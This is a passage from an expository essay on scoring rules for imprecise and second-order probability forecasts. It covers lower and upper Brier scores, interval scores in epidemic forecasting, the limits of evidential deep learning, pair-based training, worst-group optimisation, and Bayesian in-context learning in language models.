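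On a sunny day the honest range is [0.05, 0.15], so a worst-case user carries her umbrella, as she does on cloudy days, and her worst expected loss is 0.059. If the forecaster always gave country A's figures, she would leave the umbrella at home on sunny days and her worst expected loss would fall to 0.029. The honest range does worse because it leads her to guard against sunny days in country B, which are rare. But country A's figures, which lead to the best decision, put her expected loss in country B at only 0.009, a third of the true value.

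Fröhlich and Williamson saw a similar split in real data. They trained simple models to predict whether people in the United States had jobs, treating each of the fifty states as a separate distribution. They fitted a model to each state and reported all the predictions together as a range. They compared this range with single-probability models trained to do well in the worst state. In one test, the loss was 0.7 for missing someone with a job and 0.3 for wrongly predicting a job. The worst-state loss on new data was 0.127 for the range and 0.105 for the single-probability model trained for those penalties. But the range hardly ever understated the loss, while the single probabilities sometimes understated it by a lot. On other datasets, the range occasionally had the lower loss.

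This approach gives an outside standard for judging a range. The mystery coin has no such standard, because a coin with one fixed but unknown bias produces data from a single distribution, and the best forecast in this framework is that bias. Fröhlich and Williamson suspect that this is why earlier attempts to score ignorance ended in impossibility theorems.

### Losing trades and missed ones

Konek's 2019 score resembles a decision rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The score adds α times the penalty of a range's best number to (1 − α) times the penalty of its worst. Someone who uses the Hurwicz rule rates each action by a weighted average of its best and worst expected payoffs. For the range [0.2, 0.6], a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 20 cents to a complete pessimist, 60 cents to a complete optimist and 40 cents to someone halfway between. Hurwicz rules are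 Pareto-efficient, so paying the forecaster a share of such a user's payoff won't make her prefer honesty either.

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, derives scores of this kind from two sorts of mistake. Someone with the range [0.2, 0.6] will buy the $1 ticket for up to 20 cents and sell it for 60 cents or more. Between those prices she does nothing. She can go wrong by accepting a trade that loses money or by passing up one that would have made money. Let L be the weight on losses and M the weight on missed gains, and suppose tickets are available at every price from 0 to $1. Adding up the mistakes gives the range [a, b] a penalty, apart from a constant factor, of

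- L(1 − b)² + M(1 − a)² if the event happens,
- La² + Mb² if it doesn't.

This is the 2019 score with α equal to L/(L + M), so the user's choice between caution and boldness sets α.

When L is larger than M, a forecaster with an exact belief finds the high end of her best range by multiplying her odds by L/M, and the low end by dividing her odds by L/M. For example, a forecaster who believes exactly 0.38 will report [0.2, 0.6] when losses weigh about 2.45 times as much as missed gains.

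The theory is less complete when there are more than two outcomes. Konek wants every coherent credal set to be undominated under some score, and incoherent ones to be always dominated. His construction for three outcomes, which he calls "lamentably baroque", depends on two unproved conjectures. Konek's poster on the same work describes a further difficulty that Van Camp found. A condition that helps rule out incoherent sets also forces the penalty for misjudging a bet to depend only on the bet's payoff in the actual outcome, and the resulting scores suit only a narrow class of credal sets.

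### Intervals in epidemic forecasting

Forecasters already use a score for intervals on a large scale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Delphi group ran a forecasting hub for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As Konek describes, modelling teams submitted intervals for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. At first the group averaged all eligible forecasts. By November 2021 it was combining the ten models with the best scores over the previous twelve weeks, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

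The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true figure falls outside it. For an interval meant to miss a share m of the time, the penalty is 2/m times the distance from the true figure to the nearer end of the interval. For an 80% interval, m is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 times that distance.

| Forecast of admissions | Actual figure | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
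| 100 to 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 100 to 200 | 230 | 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 |
| 140 to 160 | 150 | 20 |
| 140 to 160 | 230 | 20 + 10 × 70 = 720 |

Raising the top of the interval by one admission adds 1 to the width and avoids a penalty of 10 whenever the true figure is above it. This improves the expected score until the chance of a higher figure falls to 10%. The same is true at the bottom, so a forecaster with an exact probability distribution does best by leaving a 10% chance on each side. The weighted interval score averages such scores over several values of m, which rewards her for describing more of the distribution.

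Konek notes that the Delphi group's assessors treated these intervals as imprecise forecasts. But an interval for a quantity gives the range where the quantity will probably fall, and a forecaster who is certain of the chances may still need a wide one. For 100 flips of a coin known to be fair, an honest 80% interval for the number of heads is about 44 to 56, even though the forecaster's range for the chance of heads is the single value 0.5.

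If she knew only that the chance was between 0.2 and 0.6, she would have no single 80% interval to report. The interval would be about 15 to 25 heads if the chance were 0.2, and about 54 to 66 if it were 0.6.

The interval score doesn't help with a single yes/no event either. If the event is recorded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, anyone who puts its chance between 10% and 90% does best by giving [0, 1] as their 80% interval, even someone who knows the event is a fair coin toss. Konek has warned in lecture slides against adopting a score for ranges just because it seems intuitive and has a few nice properties. He compares this to adopting the absolute-value penalty for exact probabilities.

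### Reports that suit the user

One can still object that the forecaster will report whatever suits the user's attitude to risk. In the scheme with an announced rule, she can give 0.4 to a user who averages the ends of the range and 0.5 to a worst-case user, although her belief is [0.2, 0.6] in both cases. Under Konek's score, the width of her report depends on how the user weighs the two mistakes.

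A user with one decision to make can reply that a false report does her no harm if it scores as well as the honest one. Such a report leads to an action that, under her own decision rule applied to the honest range, ranks as high as the action the honest report would lead to.

Konek goes further and argues that some tactical forecasting is useful. An expert who is too afraid of error may give a range so wide that nobody can act on it, and a score that makes her narrow it could draw out information she would otherwise withhold. Public health officials might instead choose a score that makes experts report more cautiously. For Konek, whether the forecaster should announce her true range depends on what the forecast is for.

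That defence is reasonable when the person who sets the score is the only one who uses the forecast, but it is much weaker when other people read it too. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.5 to a worst-case user, and someone else sees the report while deciding whether to pay 30 cents for the $1 ticket. If he also follows the worst-case rule, he buys the ticket. Had he seen the honest range, [0.2, 0.6], he would have refused, because the ticket might be worth only 20 cents.

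## Detecting ignorance by scoring several outcomes together

A forecaster who reports a second-order distribution doesn't need a special decision rule, because she can average over the distribution to get an expected penalty for any report. Her report for the fair coin puts all the weight on a chance of 0.5, and her report for the trick coin puts half on 0 and half on 1, so a reader can tell the two apart. In evidential deep learning, a neural network outputs a second-order distribution for each input, and developers train it with a loss that compares this distribution with the label in the data.

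### What one outcome can't check

That loss has to compare a whole distribution with a single 0 or 1. A developer could average the distribution into one probability and compute its Brier score. Honest reports for the fair coin and the trick coin both average to 0.5, so both get a penalty of 0.25. The spread of the distribution doesn't affect the loss, so the network can report any spread.

A developer could also score every chance in the distribution and average the scores. For a distribution with mean m and variance v, the average penalty is (1 − m)² + v if the event happens and m² + v if it doesn't. The variance adds to the penalty either way, so the best report has zero variance. An honest report for the trick coin gets a penalty of 0.5, since one of its two chances is exactly right and the other is completely wrong. Claiming to know that the coin is fair gets a penalty of 0.25.

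Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that the same thing happens with any convex loss, which includes log loss. They require the reported uncertainty about a coin's chance of heads to shrink as flips accumulate and, in the long run, to disappear as the estimate settles on the true chance. A network that minimises the averaged loss instead reports certainty from the start. After a single head, it minimises its loss by reporting that the coin always lands heads.

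Developers usually add a second penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues show that the report still collapses to a single chance if λ is too small, and that it never settles on the true chance if λ is too large. They also simulated the best reports for a fair coin and measured their spread by entropy, which ranges from 0 for a single chance to 9.97 for a uniform distribution.

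| λ | After 10 flips | After 1,000 flips | After 100,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

A spread of 4.87 can result from a thousand flips or a hundred thousand, depending on λ. With λ at 0.1, the spreads were also nearly the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time as for a fair coin. After a thousand flips, ordinary Bayesian updating would give the biased coin less than half the fair coin's spread.

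No loss computed from one outcome can be strictly proper for second-order distributions. Suppose a report has a penalty of x if the event happens and y if it doesn't. Someone whose second-order distribution has mean m expects a penalty of mx + (1 − m)y, regardless of the distribution's spread. The owners of a fair coin and a trick coin both have m = 1/2, so they expect the same penalty from every report, and any report that is best for one is also best for the other.

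Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, set up this expected penalty and prove impossibility results for broad classes of loss. One of their theorems is too strong, because it says that certain losses cannot be even non-strictly proper. The Brier score of the mean belongs to that class but is proper, since no report has a lower expected penalty than an honest one. Bengs et al. attribute the difficulty to the data, which contain only outcomes, while a second-order report is about chances. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance has to start from a prior.

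Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) proposes a reference distribution for judging a network's report, but warns that this distribution depends on the developer's choice of model, loss and training method. According to *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), the first paper also proves that one common type of loss has no unique best report, and that under another the best report is a single probability unless developers add a regulariser.

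*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to people's clicks, acknowledges that its loss has this flaw. It relies on an argument by Meinert and colleagues that evidential learning is a useful heuristic if developers reward spread and stop training early. That may be enough to find the inputs a network is least sure about, but the width of any one distribution then depends partly on when training stopped.

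Testing a finished model on single outcomes has the same limitation. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among cases where it reports the same distribution over chances, the variance of that distribution equals the average squared difference between those chances and the observed frequency. That average always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the test checks only the mean. A model that mistook every fair coin for a trick coin, equally likely to favor heads or tails, would pass because its mean would still be 50%.

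### Two flips of the same coin

Suppose the forecaster has to give joint probabilities for two flips of the same coin. For the fair coin, each of the four possible results has probability 0.25. The trick coin can give only two heads or two tails, each with probability 0.5. These are different probability distributions over the same four outcomes, so an ordinary strictly proper score makes a different report best for each coin.

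Under log loss, the honest forecast for the trick coin has a penalty of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 per pair. Treating the flips as independent gives −ln 0.25 = 1.386. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, ruling out mixed results for a fair coin, gets an infinite penalty half the time.

If a coin's chance of heads is θ, the probability of two heads is θ². Averaged over a second-order distribution for θ with mean m and variance v, this is m² + v, so a forecaster who gives the right probabilities for pairs of flips has also given the right variance. The table compares four coins that all have a forecast of 0.5 for a single flip. The mystery coin is equally likely to have any bias, and the factory coin is equally likely to have a bias of 1/4 or 3/4.

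| Coin | Variance of the chance | Probability of two heads | Expected log loss per pair, honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Factory | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 1.355 |
| Mystery | 0.0833 | 0.333 | 1.330 |
| Trick | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

Treating the flips as independent gives a log loss of 1.386 per pair for every coin. Reporting ignorance correctly reduces that loss by a large amount for the trick coin, but by only 0.03 per pair for the factory coin. A model would need many pairs to learn the smaller difference.

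Scoring two flips together doesn't fully determine the distribution of θ. In one bag of coins, a fifth are double-tailed and the rest land heads five eighths of the time. For a coin drawn from this bag, θ has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.0625) as for the factory coin, so the forecasts for two flips are identical. But the probability of three heads is 19.5% for the coin from the bag and 21.9% for the factory coin. In general, scoring k flips together determines the averages of θ, θ², up to θᵏ, called the first k moments.

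### Training a model on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They collect two independent answers to each input and use ordinary log loss to train a model to predict the first from the input alone, and the second after seeing the first. They compare seeing the first answer to a student looking at a neighbour's paper. A model that already knows how likely each answer is gains nothing by looking, so the amount by which its prediction improves measures what it didn't know.

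The variance for an answer is its probability multiplied by the increase in that probability once the model has seen the same answer given. For the trick coin, seeing a head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the fair coin, the increase is zero, so the variance is also zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its means and variances are right across the inputs it can't tell apart. Its second-order report can therefore be interpreted in terms of frequencies. For example, if a model calibrated this way gives 0.5 with a variance of at most 0.0005 for a large group of coins, at least 95% of those coins have a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

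They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least fifty people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, and the models had to predict what share of people chose each category. A good model should report a large variance when it hasn't learned to recognise a picture, but not when people disagree about it. The table compares the variance that several methods reported with the actual squared error of their predictions. For the harder version, the researchers added categories and scrambled the middle of each picture.

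| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Same kind of network without pairs | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Eight networks, spread of their predictions | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

All the methods learned from two labels per picture, but the others treated them as separate examples, so the improvement came from scoring the labels together rather than from having more of them. Joint scoring didn't reduce accuracy, which was 94.9% for the first three methods on the original task. The eight networks agreed just as closely on the harder version, although their error nearly tripled. The pair-trained models sometimes overfit and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the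 researchers added a small penalty to prevent this.

A second experiment used a small language model that answered requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were random true statements about the digit, such as whether it is even or how it is spelled, in varied wording. The model might give an answer a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or just because there are many ways to describe it.

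Scoring pairs of answers together can distinguish a model's ignorance from real variation in the answers. Suppose one answer in ten takes the form "That is 7" when the digit is 7. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits gives this answer a probability of 0.01, which rises to 0.1 once the model is shown that someone else gave the same answer. A model that identifies the digit with certainty gives 0.1 both times. Johnson and colleagues measure confidence by dividing the first probability by the second, which gives 0.1 for the first model and 1 for the second. They prove that for a calibrated model, the share of its answers that the true source would never give is at most one minus the average ratio.

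The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits, and the share of false ones was generally slightly below this limit. Discarding answers whose ratio was far from 1 left no more false statements than filtering by the model's probability or by agreement among repeated answers. In rare cases the ratio was 10,000 or more, usually because the sampled answer was malformed. The results are encouraging, but the model had only 19 million parameters and the researchers could generate as many pairs as they liked.

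The method also helped a model learning to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the ratio was low for routes that might cross it, so filtering by the ratio led the model to take a safe route instead.

A pair of answers measures different things depending on where the second answer comes from. If two strangers each name the capital of Georgia, their answers will often differ because they may have different Georgias in mind. A model trained on such pairs will treat the split between Tbilisi and Atlanta as chance with known odds. If both answers come from people who know which Georgia the asker meant, the answers will always match, and the model will treat the split as ignorance. A developer who wants the model to ask which Georgia the person means needs the second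 kind of pair.

### A second opinion on an X-ray

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers. In its example, a model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that get this forecast might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. The data look the same in both cases if each scan has one doctor's opinion, but with two independent opinions, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

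A model is higher-order calibrated if the distribution it reports matches the true spread of chances among the cases that get that report. Nobody observes those chances directly, but k opinions on a case give a rough estimate of its chance. If a model correctly predicts how k opinions will divide on a yes/no question, its distribution is within 1/(2√k) of the true one on average. This bound is 0.1 for 25 opinions and 0.05 for 100.

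A developer can apply this to a finished model by grouping inputs that get similar forecasts, collecting k answers for each input in a sample from each group, and reporting how the answer frequencies vary within the group. Ahdritz and colleagues did this with an image classifier, using half of the CIFAR-10H pictures divided into a hundred groups, and tested it on the other half. The estimates of how much people disagree became more accurate as k grew, with a clear gain beyond two answers. The pictures with the most model ignorance were mainly odd angles and close crops that people recognised easily, while those people disagreed about most were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

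The method has to estimate how often each possible split of opinions occurs, and the number of splits grows quickly with the number of possible answers. Ten opinions can split in 11 ways on a yes/no question and in 92,378 ways across ten categories. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair training to numerical quantities and also concludes that single outcomes reveal only the total uncertainty unless one assumes something about how the outcomes arise.

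### Log loss on a whole sequence

Language models already train on a joint score when a text contains several draws from the same source. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the log losses on the individual tokens add up to the log loss on the whole sequence.

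For two flips of the trick coin, an honest forecaster's loss is 0.693 on the first flip and 0 on the second, for a total of 0.693, as calculated above. A model that says 0.5 both times gets 1.386. The difference grows over a longer text. If ten flips of the mystery coin all land heads, a model that starts with every bias equally likely has a total loss of 2.40, against 6.93 for one that says 0.5 throughout. Adding up Brier scores would also work, as long as the forecaster sees each flip before predicting the next.

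Pretraining therefore trains a model to track its ignorance wherever a text contains repeated results from one coin, one patient population or one unreliable witness. To measure that ignorance, a researcher can have the model continue a sequence of coin flips many times and compare the frequency of heads across continuations. The frequencies will cluster around 0.5 in long continuations if the model treats the coin as fair, but each continuation will be all heads or all tails if it treats the coin as a trick coin that always lands the same way.

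Reading the continuations this way assumes that the model's forecasts are consistent with each other. By de Finetti's theorem, if the order of the flips never affects the probability of a sequence, the forecasts are exactly those of someone who has a second-order distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. Consistency also requires that the model's forecast for a later flip, averaged over its own continuations, equal its forecast for the next flip. Otherwise, flips that the model generated itself would shift its forecast on average.

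Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this requirement on models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. In the coin experiments, they showed a model 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and had it continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the limits expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further flips, the models drifted outside those limits more often. The paper also reports clear failures with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with short descriptions of patients' symptoms.

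Falck and colleagues also checked whether the spread of the continuations shrank at the Bayesian rate as the model saw more flips. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came close to the Bayesian rate. They suggest that the later GPT models may have done worse on coin flips because of instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

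The long continuations are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues limited the length of the continuations for this reason. The models they tested are also several generations old. Their results refute exact Bayesian updating in those models, but the models may still approximate it.

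Work since 2025 supports the claim that language models are approximately Bayesian. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) finds that models update on biased coin flips in a broadly Bayesian way, and attributes their errors more to poor starting assumptions than to faulty updating. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) notes that reordering examples can change a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian forecasting, but also shows that a model's extra log loss over a sequence is the sum of its departures from a Bayesian forecaster at each step. This sum can stay small.

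This helps explain why training does not remove such inconsistencies. A model that forecasts 0.52 where a Bayesian would forecast 0.5 has an extra expected loss of only 0.0008 per flip, or 0.08 over a hundred flips, out of a total of about 69. The same bias matters more when the model generates its own flips, because each extra head can raise the next forecast further.

A more direct test would describe the coin to the model. After ten straight heads, a model told that the coin is fair should still assign heads a probability of 0.5 on the next flip, while one told that every bias is equally likely should assign 11/12. *BayesBench* (2026) includes prompts that describe a coin as fair and prompts that describe its bias as unknown, but its main experiments use only the second kind. Even a model that passed this test might be unable to express its ignorance in words, since Yang and colleagues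 report that stated uncertainty stayed high and flat as examples accumulated and errors fell.

### When there is no second draw

Many questions have no second outcome to score. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once, and the same is true of an election. A forecaster can treat similar patients or elections as repeated draws, but she must then decide which ones are similar enough to have the same probability, and that choice affects the variance she reports.

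Repeating a factual question doesn't help either. If someone checks twice whether a claim is true, both checks give the same result, like two flips of the trick coin. A model that gives the claim a probability of 0.6 should predict two "true" results with probability 0.6 and two "false" results with probability 0.4. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whether the 0.6 comes from a long investigation or a quick guess. A joint score can show that the uncertainty is all ignorance, but not how much evidence the probability is based on.

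Scoring several outcomes together also elicits a single second-order distribution, not a credal set. Suppose a coin of unknown origin has either two heads or two tails, and the forecaster has no weights for the two possibilities. She knows that two flips will match, and a score on pairs rewards her for saying so. But her honest probability for two heads is anything from 0 to 1. "Two heads" is a yes/no event, so by the dominance proof some single number scores better than that range. She can report that she doesn't know the coin's chance of heads, but she still has to invent weights for the two possibilities.

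With enough cases, a developer can measure the weights instead of inventing them. If a hospital has thousands of scans with several opinions on each, the developer can measure the share of clear and ambiguous scans. A language model similarly gets these weights from its training text. If most coins in that text are fair, the model will learn to treat a new coin as probably fair, even if the person asking found it outside a factory that makes trick coins.

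## Whether scores that elicit a range can also train one

A forecaster who reports 0.25 and 0.75 under the lower- and upper-Brier scores already believes the range [0.25, 0.75] when she hears the rules. She compares possible reports by their worst expected penalty, and the scores give her a reason to report the range she believes. Singh and colleagues likewise define their forecaster as someone whose true belief is a set of distributions.

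Training has to produce the belief as well as the report. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average loss over batches of outcomes, and no step computes a worst-case probability. A score that elicits a range from someone who already has one can therefore fail to train a model to report one.

### Average loss closes the range

In an example I worked out, an event happens 25% of the time in one data source and 75% of the time in another. The model sees both equally often and can't tell which source a case comes from. If it reports x, its average Brier loss is (x − 0.5)² + 0.25, so it learns to report 0.5.

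If a model has two outputs, one can be trained on the lower-Brier score and the other on the upper-Brier score. The extra 1 that each score adds in one of the two outcomes changes what a worst-case forecaster reports, but it doesn't depend on the report x, so it has no effect on the gradient. After an outcome y (1 or 0), the Brier, lower-Brier and upper-Brier losses all have slope 2(x − y), so two outputs that start equal stay equal throughout training. Averaged over both sources, the lower- and upper-Brier losses are both x² − x + 1, which is lowest at 0.5.

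The randomised score of Singh and colleagues does no better on pooled outcomes. If the ends of the reported range are 0.5 + u and 0.5 + v, the average loss is 0.25 + (u² + uv + v²)/3. The loss is 0.271 for the range [0.25, 0.75] and 0.25 for the single number 0.5, so training shrinks the range to 0.5.

The 0.5 is calibrated overall, since half of the events happen, but it is wrong by 25 percentage points on each source. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a similar example of a calibrated predictor that is wrong for a small group of patients. A different loss wouldn't help while the two sources are pooled, because a fair coin would produce the same record of single outcomes.

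### Training on the worst source

The trainer can change this by recording the source of each outcome. Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, computes the average loss for each group and lowers the highest.

With the plain Brier score, the two sources have equal losses at 0.5, and moving the report in either direction raises one of them, so the model still reports 0.5. With the lower-Brier score, the 25% source has the higher loss for every report above 0, so the trainer minimises 1 − 0.5x + x², which is lowest at 0.25. With the upper-Brier score, the 75% source has the higher loss for every report below 1, and the output settles at 0.75, so the model now reports the range [0.25, 0.75].

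The width comes from how the trainer divided the data. The outcomes are the same in every row of this table:

| Groups | Plain Brier | Lower-Brier | Upper-Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two random halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The two sources | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Events and non-events | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

More data wouldn't narrow the range, since the model could see a billion outcomes from each source and still report [0.25, 0.75]. If 99% of the cases came from the 25% source, ordinary training would give 0.255, but worst-group training would give the same range. Ignoring the proportions is sensible if the next case could come from either source and nobody knows how likely each is, but it wastes information if the proportions will stay the same.

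Fröhlich and Williamson accept this reading of the width and leave open how to add the forecaster's own ignorance to their main model. In their employment test across fifty states, California had 302,640 examples and Wyoming had 4,552, but each state contributed one prediction to the range.

Worst-group training with an ordinary proper score can also make a single number less reliable. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick prove in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) that the best predictor under this objective can have unequal calibration errors across groups. If an event happens 10% of the time in one source and 40% in the other, worst-group Brier training gives 0.4, which is right for the second source but 30 percentage points too high for the first. The first source still has the lower total loss, 0.18 against 0.24, because its outcomes are easier to predict.

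The randomised score needs more than group labels. In the original example, [0.25, 0.75] has an expected loss of 0.271 on each source and 0.5 has 0.25, so worst-group training still collapses the range to 0.5. Training restores the range if the drawn weight w also applies to the sources, with 1 − w on the first source's loss and w on the second's. The best report is then 0.25 + 0.5w, so the ends must be 0.25 and 0.75.

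*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) also presents a way to train without settling how to combine the sources. The method looks for a kind of Pareto improvement across the possible ways of weighting them. The paper rejects using a uniform distribution over those weights to represent ignorance, because that makes the learning problem precise again. The user chooses among the resulting predictors later, but the trainer still has to supply separate sources.

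Language-model training has begun to use groups as well. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by a rule such as their current difficulty. If a developer used the lower- and upper-Brier scores to train stated confidence on such groups, the range would tend to run from the success rate on hard prompts to the rate on easy ones, at least where the model couldn't tell hard prompts from easy ones. That range might be worth knowing, but it wouldn't be specific to the prompt the model is answering.

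### What a worst-case loss can learn

Property elicitation is the study of which facts about a distribution one can find by minimising an expected loss. Minimising expected squared error, for example, gives the mean. *Property elicitation on imprecise probabilities*, by Bailie and Derr, extends this to sets of distributions, where the trainer minimises the worst expected loss over the set.

Under some conditions on the loss, the answer is always the ordinary property of the distribution in the set that is hardest to predict, as it was for the worst-case forecaster's report. With squared error, the answer is the mean of the distribution with the largest variance.

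They also give conditions that any learnable property must meet. One is that filling in the gaps in a set can't change the property's value, so no worst-case loss can distinguish the factory coin, with a bias of 1/4 or 3/4, from a coin with any bias in between. Another is that if two sets have the same value, their union must have it too. The width of a range fails this test, because the sets {0.25} and {0.75} both have a width of zero but their union has a width of 0.5. So no single worst-case loss can teach a model how wide its range should be.

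A single loss that scores both ends of the range fails for a related reason. The answer the model learns must be right for some single probability in the set, and the two ends are equal for a single probability, so the model reports one number instead of a range. The lower- and upper-Brier scores avoid this only because each has its own worst case, which requires two separate training problems. These results describe what a model learns with unlimited data, and Bailie and Derr leave open whether their conditions are sufficient.

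### Ranges that image classifiers learn

Most datasets lack labelled sources, so researchers who train credal predictors (models that output sets of distributions) have to construct the alternatives. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats a single training set as a mixture of unseen domains and trains against the worst reweighting of it.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train several networks, each on a different share of every batch, from the hardest half of the examples to all of them. They use the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give a class as its range. They call the choice of how to reweight the examples "a subjective design choice", because nobody knows what the test data will be like.

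They tested whether the ranges were wider on unfamiliar pictures, using a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. With twenty networks trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ensemble scored 90.6% at recognising CIFAR-100 pictures as unfamiliar. An earlier method that turns an ordinary ensemble's predictions into ranges scored 91.6%, and the new method scored 92.5%. Roughly half the gain came from using ranges and half from the new training. When the unfamiliar pictures were photographs of house numbers, the new method scored 97.4% and the ordinary ensemble 94.8%.

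This test checks only the order of the widths, so halving every width would leave the score unchanged. Wang and colleagues say they use it because there is no true value of a model's ignorance to compare with. When they raised the minimum share of examples from 50% to 90%, the scores barely changed.

This method can also produce a range when the odds are known. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, prove that a strictly proper score generally stops being proper when only losses above a threshold count. In their log loss example, the best report is about 0.61 when the true probability is 0.8.

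The same effect distorts the ensemble's range. Suppose the training set consists only of flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The hardest half of the flips contains all the tails, which are 20% of the total, and heads that make up another 30%. Heads are therefore 60% of that half, and the network trained on it reports 0.6. The network trained on all the flips reports 0.8, so the range is [0.6, 0.8] even though the odds are known exactly. If the training set instead has one flip from each of many coins of unknown bias, and half the flips land heads, every network reports 0.5 and the range has no width. This is less of a problem with pictures, because most have one clear label and a high loss usually means an unusual picture rather than an unlucky draw.

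A more direct approach is to put ranges in the training labels. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) does this with a network with two outputs. One minimises the worst loss over the distributions the label allows, and the other minimises the best loss. If 35 of 50 people call a picture a cat, the label becomes "at least 70% cat". With only two classes, the outputs would learn 0.7 and 1, the ends of the supplied range.

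On the crowd-labelled pictures of CIFAR-10H, this network matched an ensemble of five at 87.0% accuracy. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.9%, compared with 4.3% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, with another network's predictions as labels, its accuracy was 77.2% to the ensemble's 72.7%, and its calibration error was 10.6% to the ensemble's 29.9%. These figures measure only the midpoint of the two outputs. Wang and Chau say that the calibration of the range needs a separate analysis.

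Their results show that training can produce useful ranges when someone supplies ranges as labels. But the widths of those labels measure disagreement, so 7 votes out of 10 give the same label as 35 out of 50, and a single vote gives a label with no width.

### Ranges from the amount of evidence

In two papers, a team at LMU Munich derives the width of the range from the training data, without using a score that rewards width. The team keeps every probability that explains the data nearly as well as the best fit, and a threshold α sets how close the fit must be.

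*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) derives ranges from a single trained model. For each class, the method raises and lowers the model's raw score by the same amount on every input until the training data become less than α times as likely as before. This requires no retraining, so it works on large models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. But the shift multiplies a class's odds by the same factor on every input. If the odds can double or halve within the likelihood limit, every forecast of 0.5 becomes [1/3, 2/3], whether or not the input resembles the training data. The range therefore reflects how much evidence there is about the model's overall settings and adds no information about the individual input.

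Löhr and colleagues make the range local. They count the training examples that resemble the new one, giving closer examples more weight, and keep the probabilities that explain those examples well enough. If the similar examples split evenly between two classes, their formula gives these ranges:

| Weight of similar examples | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | [0.32, 0.68] | [0.20, 0.80] |
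| 100 | [0.44, 0.56] | [0.39, 0.61] |
| 1,000 | [0.48, 0.52] | [0.47, 0.53] |

This method comes closer to giving readers what they want from a range, because its range narrows as evidence accumulates. The designer still chooses α and what counts as similar. If plenty of data from the 25% and 75% sources were mixed together, the method would report a narrow range around 0.5, because it measures how precisely the data determine the average.

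### A model that reads the scoring rule

One can reply that a language model, unlike a mere curve fitted to outcomes, can read a description of the score, reason about its reward and choose a report, much as the forecaster in the theorems does. If it is told that a coin's chance of heads is between 25% and 75%, it might work out that 0.25 is the safest report under the lower-Brier score and 0.75 under the upper-Brier score.

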